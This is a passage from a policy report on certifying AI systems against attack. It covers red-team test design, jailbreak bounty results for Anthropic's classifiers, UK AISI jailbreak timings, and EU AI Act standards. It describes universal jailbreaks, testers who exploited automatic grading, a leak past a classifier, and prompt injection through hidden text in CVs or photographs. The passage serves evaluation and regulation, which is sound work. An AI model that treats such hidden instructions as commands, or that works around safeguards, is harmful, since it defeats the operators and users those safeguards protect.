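Although a model's answers are unpredictable, an attack that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts can be scored like guessing a pass number. If the retailer allows 60 messages an hour, the fraudster needs about 33 hours on average, which is worth 1 point. Limiting each customer to ten messages a day would raise the average to 200 days and the score to 19, if he couldn't open more accounts.

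A much bigger difference is how easily attacks can be copied. Each person who repeats Roche's attack has to get hold of a device, open it and measure it, whereas someone who repeats a jailbreak may only have to paste a paragraph. Finding the jailbreak might take an expert's skill and three months, which scores 16 points, while repeating it from a forum post scores 0. An AI certificate should therefore report separate figures for how hard an attack is to find and how hard it is to repeat, and give much more weight to the second.

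Chip products also stay unchanged long enough for evaluators to examine them. Each numbered version of Infineon's library stayed in use for years, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight.

They also have shared experience to draw on. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), a guidance page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that smartcard scoring draws on past evaluations and on advice from the industry and a joint group on hardware attacks. The agency's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) builds on a document that European certification bodies had already used. Laboratories in different countries can therefore start from the same idea of what counts as an expert or specialised equipment.

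This work has barely begun for AI. The nine technical communities that CCUF listed in March 2026 cover products such as databases, printers and USB drives, and AI appears only as a possible subject for a new one. Standards committees have started projects on evaluating AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the working group responsible for security evaluation, reports that one draft defines an attack potential table for image recognition, in uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance. A laboratory that wanted to grade attacks on the retailer's agent would have to adapt that table or write its own, and a second laboratory might well give the same attack a different score.

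## Red-team tests of AI systems

A law could require the retailer to have a red team attack its agent before release, without waiting for an agreed way to score attacks on AI. The test would produce a meaningful pass or fail only if the law also set its conditions, because "the red team found nothing" can describe an afternoon's work by a trainee or six months' work by experts.

### What a requirement has to specify

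For the retailer's refund agent, a usable requirement might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Obtain a refund the retailer doesn't owe, or another customer's address |
| Access and knowledge | Everything a customer can use, including the photograph button, plus the name of the underlying model |
| Skill | Two people who have each broken at least three commercial agents |
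| Effort | 80 working hours in total, with no limit on messages |
| Stopping rule | The team works the full 80 hours, even if it succeeds earlier |
| What counts as a break | One method reaches the goal in at least three of ten fresh attempts |
| After a fix | The same team gets another 40 hours with the repaired agent |
| Usefulness | The agent still pays at least 95% of valid claims |

Suppose the team finds a photograph after 60 hours that gets an undeserved refund in two of ten attempts, and it finds nothing better in the time left. The agent passes, but it would have failed on the same evidence if the requirement had counted any undeserved refund as a break. The stricter rule seems right here, because a thief can also make ten attempts. But if the test had lasted only 40 hours, the agent would have passed under either rule.

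Red-team results depend heavily on the test conditions. If a regulator allowed at most 5% of attacks to succeed, GPT-5.4 would pass on Cisco's single-message attacks, of which 2.74% succeeded, but fail when the attacker could continue the conversation, where 24.68% succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 would also pass the first test and fail the second, with rates of 2.19% and 11.16%. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of conversational attacks was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, so the requirement must also specify the model's settings. Kaur concludes that a harm rate depends on the procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as on the model.

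The rule for retesting after a fix is easy to neglect. If the team only repeats the attack that worked, the retailer can pass by blocking that one photograph. If the retailer can order new tests until it passes one, it will probably pass soon. An agent that a team would break 60% of the time has a 78% chance of surviving at least one of three independent tests. Drug trials had a similar problem, and one remedy was to make researchers register each trial before running it. A red-team requirement could similarly count every test the developer starts.

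### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic protects its models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that monitor what users send and what the model writes and stop the exchange if it seems harmful. The company trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a two-month private test of an early version of their system. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, knew how the system was built, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that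 of an unguarded model's answer.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the red-teaming took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's advertised figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the cautious, lower end of that range. The safeguards held, since none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions.

The safeguards held under that definition of a break. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, so there would have been at least nine breaks if answering a majority had been enough. If the answers also had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, there would have been none, because no report met that standard on more than five questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because the most successful participants had mainly exploited the automatic grading.

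One report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but an error in the installation had let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier detected harmful content. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in research on classifiers. A certificate for the whole product would have to count it, because the leaked text is equally dangerous whichever component failed.

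This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so selling it would have been impractical. Unless a red-team test limits wrongful refusals, a developer could pass it with a system that refuses too many legitimate requests to be useful.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post, reports on a later challenge, open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000. If the challenge had ended after five days, the company would have had a second clean result.

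The difference in results does not necessarily mean that the public was better at this than the invited testers, or that the system in the challenge was weaker. If both systems were equally strong and testers found a universal jailbreak once in 3,700 hours on average, a test of 4,720 hours would find none with probability e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%. By the rule of three, the private test could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one break in 1,600 hours. Both calculations overstate how much the test shows because they treat all hours as interchangeable, when a tester's hundredth hour is not equivalent to a new tester's first.

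Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weakness.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four generations of the safeguards. It classes a break as "high-risk" if a single method gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

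| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks that covered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap screening, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

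The production version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. When Anthropic ran it silently on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. This safeguard is therefore practical to use, unlike the one that refused 44% of traffic.

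The production version's lead in security is less certain. If it were no better than the version before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk breaks on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even a safeguard as weak as the previous generation would have about a 12% chance of one or none. The bounty terms, the questions and the protected models also changed between rounds.

The third row is the clearest example of a pass that depended on who was attacking. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty programme found a method that covered all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The system would therefore have passed if a regulator had specified testing by paid volunteers from a bounty platform, but failed if the regulator had specified experts with their own software.

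Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a jailbreak lowers the quality of the model's answers. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but its score dropped to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A would-be poisoner who gets wrong answers two times in three gains much less than one with full use of the model, so counting breaks alone can mislead. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability gained, the scope and the ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The proposal resembles the CVSS scores that software companies use to rate the severity of security flaws. A requirement could then define a break as any jailbreak above a stated grade, if evaluators could agree on the grades.

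### How long the British experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards from several leading developers, with its own staff acting as attackers. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

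The time needed to get past safeguards had risen sharply in some cases. AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, by how long an expert took to get answers to forbidden biological questions. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the later one, which required a new attack. That is a fortyfold improvement, and a novice would presumably need far longer. But seven hours is only about one working day for one expert, and on the Common Criteria scale an attack that takes up to a day scores no points for time.

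The improvement was uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and a system that took hours to jailbreak for biological requests often took much less time on other subjects. Models that anyone can download were especially vulnerable, because their users can remove the safeguards. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from one public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into defence.

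AISI had not published a second edition by late October 2026, so these times describe models released up to October 2025. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A regulator could demand a system that takes experts a long time to break, but this evidence gives her no grounds to demand one they can't break.

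### Effort as the quantity to certify

Effort is an appealing measure because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. If an expert needs three weeks to break the retailer's agent and can use the method only once before the retailer notices, stealing the price of a table isn't worth her time. Measuring effort also distinguishes between systems that would otherwise all be called "broken", such as AISI's ten-minute and seven-hour models.

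A certificate would have to specify whose effort it counts. The one high-risk break in Anthropic's production version took its finder 30 hours, but all the testers together had worked 1,736 hours. A vendor could accurately report either figure and would have an incentive to publish the larger one. The larger figure is more useful for estimating what a crowd of attackers would achieve. The smaller one shows what a single capable person can do, though it comes from the person who happened to succeed.

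If nobody breaks the system, the certificate can give only a lower limit on the effort an attack requires. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures this effort in money instead of hours. It reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and it puts the cost for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each. Bounties are another source of prices. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. If such a bounty goes unclaimed, the attack may cost more than the reward, but perhaps few skilled people heard of the offer or wanted to hand over their method.

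Attack success rates can also be converted into a rough estimate of attacker effort. For chemical weapons questions, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. Both numbers are low for an attacker who can automate the attempts. However, attempts aren't really independent, and the developer may close an account that repeatedly triggers alarms.

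The measured effort of an attack can fall sharply once somebody shares a method. *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), another FAR.AI report, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area of harm tested. However long the jailbreak took to find, repeating it took almost no effort. This is another reason to report the difficulty of finding an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it.

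Automation will erode the measure more gradually. Hours of expert work indicate an attack's difficulty less well once experts have software that tries thousands of variations overnight, as AISI's new technique and the work of the experts who broke Anthropic's third system both suggest. Money is a better measure than hours here because it can include the computing bill. But computing is getting cheaper and attacking models are improving, so $14,000 may buy a much more extensive attack in July 2027 than in July 2026. A certificate should at least state when the tests were done and which tools the testers used.

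### Whether independent teams agree

The effort needed to break a system would be a poor basis for certification if every laboratory measured it differently. The little evidence available suggests that red teams agree more on which systems are strong than on how strong they are.

In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, Claude Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood attack, and Grok 4.5 was one of the two that attackers broke easily. In August, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, put the same two models at the top and bottom of its security ranking. This agreement is encouraging, but the extremes are the easiest part of a ranking to get right. A certifier would mostly have to judge systems near the pass mark, where the choice of test can change the order. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost level in Cisco's single-message test,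 but in conversations, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

Sources agree less on whether a system has been broken at all. A month before FAR.AI's result, the blog Schneier on Security announced the opposite in the headline *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Both can be right, since a jailbreak that obtains one forbidden answer is not a universal jailbreak, and a developer can repair a weakness within a month. But a buyer who saw only one of the two would have badly misjudged how much was known.

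A regulator could reduce the variation by having every team first attack a reference system with known weaknesses. If a team needs five hours to find a weakness that usually takes twenty, the regulator would need to adjust its later times, and a team that never finds it shouldn't certify systems. Each team should also attack a system believed to be sound, because on Kaur's analysis its results mean little if it breaks sound and unsound systems equally often.

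### The case for and against a legal duty

Supporters of a legal duty to red-team can point to attacks that fixed tests miss. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When they used one simple attack on its safeguards, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%. A fixed suite of direct requests would have given this model an almost perfect score. Nasr and colleagues found the same reversal when they used adaptive attacks against a dozen published defences. A law that requires only a fixed suite gives developers a legal reason to prepare for those tests, but not to look for what they leave out.

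Opponents can answer that a test suite that included the simple attack would also have caught it, at much lower cost. The DeepSeek case supports them more strongly, because the attack that worked was already public and no red-teamer had to rediscover it. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red-teaming as slow, costly and inconsistent, and say it tends to overlook some kinds of attack.

Red-team tests are expensive at professional rates. Anthropic's private test cost only $95,000 for about 4,720 hours, or some $20 an hour, because most of the participants worked for a prize they didn't win. A consultancy that charged $200 an hour would bill more than $900,000 for the same time. A large developer can afford that for each major model, but a small company that adapts somebody else's model can't. The retailer's 80 hours would cost $16,000 at the same rate, which is tolerable for an agent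 that pays out money but excessive for one that recommends products. A duty to test would therefore have to depend on the harm at stake.

Legal certainty is a more serious objection. With a fixed suite, a developer can run the test before the regulator does and know roughly where it stands. A red-team test is partly a lottery. Suppose a given team finds a break at a constant average rate, and the law fails any system that it breaks within the allotted time:

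| Average time this team needs to find a break | Chance of passing a 40-hour test | Chance of passing a 400-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2% | Almost 0 |
| 100 hours | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 hours | 96% | 67% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.6% | 96% |

The 40-hour test reliably rejects a system that takes 10 hours to break and rarely rejects one that takes 1,000. Between those extremes, two equally strong systems can easily get opposite verdicts by luck, and the developer of the one that failed could fairly complain. A longer test shifts this luck to stronger systems but does not remove it. A regulator should therefore set the length so that the systems she most wants to keep off the market almost always fail, and accept that a pass provides little information about systems much stronger than that.

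The remaining danger is that red-teaming becomes a token exercise. A developer that only has to "conduct red-teaming" can hire an obliging firm for two days, forbid it to test the photograph button, and file the clean report. This would be worse than a fixed suite, which at least contains known attacks. The elements in the retailer's table prevent most of this if someone other than the developer approves them, as the authorities do for bank tests. Trying the team on the reference system with known weaknesses would expose incompetence, but it would not expose a competent team that chose to go easy on its client.

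On this evidence, a red-team duty should add to the fixed suite, not replace it. Gray Swan already uses attacks from its public contests in its benchmarks. A law could require both tests for systems that can cause serious harm, and add each successful attack to the suite. If the red team broke a system within the set time, the developer could not release it until the developer had fixed the flaw and the team had tried again. The retailer would then pay once for someone to discover the trick with the photograph, and an inexpensive automated test could try it on the next shop's agent.

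## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, but it leaves the technical detail to European standards, most of which are unfinished. EU law does not require a red-team test in which the attackers choose the conditions, even for high-risk uses.

The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so a hiring program makes a better example. Suppose a software company builds a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers, using a language model rented from a large developer. This use is high-risk, so the company (the "provider", in the Act's terms) must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the program in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, confirms that a provider based in California has the same duty.

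### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The robustness rule covers accidents, requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a garbled date in a CV. Under the cybersecurity rule, the system must also resist unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. For example, a job applicant might add an instruction to rank her first, hidden in her CV as white text on a white background.

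The article lists five AI-specific problems that a provider's measures must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates a ready-made component used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information such as training data
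- flaws in the model itself

For each type of attack, the provider may need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The article sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum hours of expert testing. It requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a provider and a regulator could easily disagree about what that means for a hiring program.

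The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also unclear. The applicant has permission to upload a CV but not to change the ranking, so the rule most naturally covers her. The phrase fits less well if a recruiter jailbreaks the program to reject older applicants, because the recruiter's employer is the program's authorised user.

### Who checks the system

The software company assesses the hiring program itself, under a procedure called internal control. It verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, registers the program in an EU database and starts selling it. No outside body has to test the program by attacking it, or read its technical documentation, before employers use it.

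| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | The provider |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications and chooses to assess the system itself |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own legislation requires |

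Under the second row, a company that sells emotion recognition software must use a notified body while the standards are missing, but once they exist it can avoid outside assessment by following them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and set a similar rule for products. Some manufacturers can keep an existing right to assess their own products, but only if they apply harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A standard therefore defines the test and can also remove the requirement for an outside tester.

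The Act's biometric category excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the bank's selfie check described in the discussion of scope. Injection attacks are a well-known threat to these systems, but that threat doesn't trigger assessment by a notified body under the Act.

When a notified body is involved, it can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It could use these powers to require experts to attack the system. But the Act doesn't require this in every assessment, so a notified body that was satisfied with a test of 2,000 typed messages could issue a certificate on that basis.

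### Three ways to earn a presumption

A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that doubts the hiring program must then show that the program falls short of Article 15. Article 40 limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers.

The second way is a certificate from a European cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal. The certificate counts only as far as it covers Article 15. The EU has a cybersecurity scheme based on the Common Criteria, but a certificate for the chip in the company's servers would provide no evidence about hidden text in a CV.

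The third way is through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of products with digital components. The EU added a cross-reference to this law to the AI Act in 2026. If a high-risk system meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the law deems it to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This should prevent a company from passing with only good passwords and prompt updates, but for most products the manufacturer writes the declaration without outside review. Standards for this law are also at an early stage. The first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

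### The draft cybersecurity standard

The standard meant to support Article 15's rule on attackers is prEN 18282. In May 2026, a draft entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), uses the same five problems as Article 15. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the proposal that started the project, already had nearly the same scope.

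The draft adds one important subject, threats to generative AI. It defines indirect prompt injection, such as the white text in the CV or the grey note on the retailer's photograph, and direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions himself. Many jailbreaks would count as direct prompt injection.

However, the draft gives generative AI about a page at most. That part lacks the separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control that data poisoning and the other four problems each have. An attack on a language model can also count as an adversarial example or a confidentiality attack, so other parts of the draft will sometimes apply. But the draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change from a typical one, and a page of persuasive text doesn't fit that definition well.

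Anyone can read the opening of the draft in a free sample, which stops among the definitions on page 13. The testing clause starts on page 36, so only its headings are public without the full document. They show that CEN-CENELEC have included the right subjects:

| Heading in the testing clause | What a useful rule would settle |
|---|---|
| Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | Who chooses the attacks, and whether that person can go beyond the provider's list |
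| Attacker knowledge assumptions | Whether testers know the model, the defences or the source code |
| Composite and red-team testing | Skill, hours, access and whether testers can combine attacks |
| Acceptance criteria | What counts as a break, and how many breaks fail the system |

The right-hand column describes what an assessor would need. The headings don't show how much of it the draft provides, but the page numbers give some indication. In the contents list of the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), red-team testing and acceptance criteria both start on page 40, as do the next clause and its first three subsections, so each can hardly be longer than a short paragraph or two. That is enough space for a strict pass mark, but not for a full set of test conditions for hiring programs, medical scanners and border control systems. The draft also has no normative references,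 meaning it doesn't make any other document compulsory, so it can't be relying on an outside test suite or points table for the missing detail.

The draft's introduction contains three further limits. The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting servers and passwords, which remains necessary. A provider may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation. The draft also "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", because no one can eliminate every risk.

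The last statement is accurate and consistent with the Act, which requires appropriate rather than perfect protection. The permission to use alternatives is harder to judge. It is sensible in a field where a defence can fail within months, but under internal control the same company writes and accepts the justification.

### The amended timetable

The European Union planned to apply most of the rules for high-risk AI from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

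Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). In September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by postponing proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

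One harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was in place by October 2026. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The software company can use a harmonised standard for how it organises its work, but none yet specifies how well the hiring program must withstand a dishonest applicant. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed standards on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment among those in development.

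The cybersecurity draft entered enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). Serbia's standards institute (ISS) gave 6 July as the closing date in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The result does not appear to be public.

The enquiry on the quality management standard opened on 30 October 2025, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, so the standard took just under a year to go from enquiry to citation. If the cybersecurity standard moves at roughly the same pace, the Commission would cite it in late April 2027, about seven months before the hiring rules apply, which would be tight but workable. It may well take longer than the quality management standard, because committee members can disagree about which attacks a provider must withstand.

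A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment until it makes a significant change to the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption spares companies a rush of assessments, but it also gives them a reason to launch before December 2027.

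Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly delayed enforcement and left the Act's excessive demands in place. She is right that a later date doesn't make Article 15 clearer. But enforcing it in August 2026 would have left companies to guess what "appropriate" protection meant, and authorities would have struggled to compare their guesses.

### An attack outside the standard

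Suppose the Commission has cited the May draft without changes, the company has followed every clause, and somebody then manipulates the rankings. The effect of the presumption depends on how the attack was done:

| Attack on the hiring program | Does the draft cover it? | Position of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a CV | Yes, as indirect prompt injection | It has the presumption, and an authority must show that the protection was inadequate |
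| False examples slipped into the training data | Yes, as data poisoning | The same |
| A stolen staff password, used to rewrite the program's instructions | The theft is conventional cybersecurity, which the draft excludes | It needs another standard, a certificate, the Cyber Resilience Act or its own evidence |
| A kind of attack that nobody had described | Not by name | Open to dispute |

As the first row shows, the presumption of conformity can survive a successful attack that harms applicants, because Article 15 doesn't require systems to withstand every attack. To rebut the presumption, an authority would have to show that the company skipped part of the standard or that its protection fell short of the legal requirement. That should be easy if a line of white text worked nine times in ten, but much harder if the attack took an expert three weeks.

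The last row is the most difficult. An authority could start from Article 40, which limits the presumption of conformity to what the standard covers. Article 15 requires resistance to attacks by third parties in general, and the five problems it lists are only those that the measures must at least address. On this reading, the presumption does not cover an attack that the standard leaves out, and the company has to prove that its protection was appropriate.

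The draft contains a process for identifying threats as well as a list of them, so the company could reasonably reply that the standard covers new attacks by making providers look for them. A provider that searched properly would then keep the presumption even if it missed something. This argument is persuasive if nobody could have foreseen the method, but weak if the method had been on a public forum for six months, since a proper search should have found it. No court has ruled on the point, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

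Authorities can act under either reading. Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. If the cause is a defect in the standard, a formal objection can lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. But both remedies require someone to notice the problem first, and applicants who have lost jobs to a cheat will probably never find out. Liability law determines whether they could claim compensation.

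The presumption of conformity therefore determines who has to prove what about a company's precautions, but an attacker may still choose a method the committee didn't consider.

The Omnibus itself contains a more concrete duty against misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, which the European Union explains includes foreseeable ways around them. The provider must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

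This rule has no numerical pass mark either, but it includes two tests that an assessor can apply: whether a break can be repeated, and whether the provider responds to new breaks as required. A standard for Article 15 could usefully include both.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Critics object that private organisations are defining what a public law requires. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation took this complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, the organisation had already sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must respect the rule of law, including transparency and rights to participate. The Commission refused to release the minutes of the AI standards committee to the public, citing data protection and copyright.

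In November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to oversee the process. Two days later, she announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, which gave the critics some support (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

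Defenders can point out that legislators are badly placed to write attack tests. National bodies vote on each draft, and Smith notes that 17 partner or liaison organisations can comment on the AI committee's work. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board of OWASP, an open community for software security, that material from its AI security project had gone into the Act's security standard. The Commission also reviews a standard before citing it, and providers can comply in another way.

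This defence is convincing on expertise but less so on secrecy. The more people read a draft, the more likely someone is to notice a missing threat. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justified access to harmonised standards on toy safety, since such standards form part of EU law. By the same reasoning, red-teamers should arguably be able to read the acceptance criteria for AI while the committee can still change them. This openness would expose vague criteria sooner, although it wouldn't be enough to produce good ones.

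Some critics want the Commission to write the rules itself. The Act lets it adopt "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, and the European Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would use this power to replace deficient standards. Common specifications would make a public body responsible for the threat list, but drafting them would still involve the same technical choices, probably made by many of the same experts.

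### General-purpose models

The developer of the model inside the hiring program has separate duties. The Act calls such a model "general-purpose" because it can do many different tasks. Developers have extra duties if their model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft. The adversarial testing requirement is the Act's clearest requirement to attack an AI system on purpose, but it doesn't specify how long to test, what kind of attacker to simulate or what counts as passing. It also concerns large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a developer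 could meet it thoroughly without testing whether a hiring program will follow instructions written in a CV.

In 2025, independent experts drafted the Commission's Code of Practice for these models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company may go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through this process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

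The exception for failed searches is reasonable while experts are scarce, but a company's demanding contract terms may deter every qualified applicant. The "similarly safe" exception is riskier, because a new model can resemble its predecessor on every known test and still have a weakness its predecessor lacks. Outside evaluators are the people most likely to find that weakness.

A developer that follows the Code gets no presumption of conformity, because the Act reserves that benefit for harmonised standards. The European Union describes the Code's legal effect as limited. A developer can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the Commission can question the result without first overturning a legal presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so no developer could yet obtain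 the presumption.

The Commission has more freedom over general-purpose models than the authorities will have over a hiring program that follows a cited standard. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of these models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's experts can test conditions that the developer left out, and a developer cannot prepare completely for those tests by following a fixed standard.

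The Commission's AI Office also supervises many systems that developers build on their own models. If the large developer sold a rival hiring program, the AI Office would oversee it and could inspect the developer's premises and order access to the system. A national authority would oversee the software company's program, even though both programs might run on the same model and be vulnerable to the same line of white text.

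The software company therefore needs to know what the developer's tests found. The Omnibus requires them to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply with the Act, and authorities can fine a party that fails to do so. A useful agreement would cover known prompt injections and the conditions under which the developer tested them. The company could then spend its testing budget on attacks the developer had no reason to try, such as CVs with hidden text in the file formats its customers accept.

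## Audits and safety frameworks for frontier AI

The software company can ask for the developer's test results, but it can't easily tell whether the developer ran the tests properly or left out bad results. An outside auditor could find out. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire one every year, and six companies have promised the White House to do so by the end of December 2026. In both cases the auditor mainly examines the developer's rules and controls, and neither arrangement requires anyone to attack the model.

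### What the auditor signs

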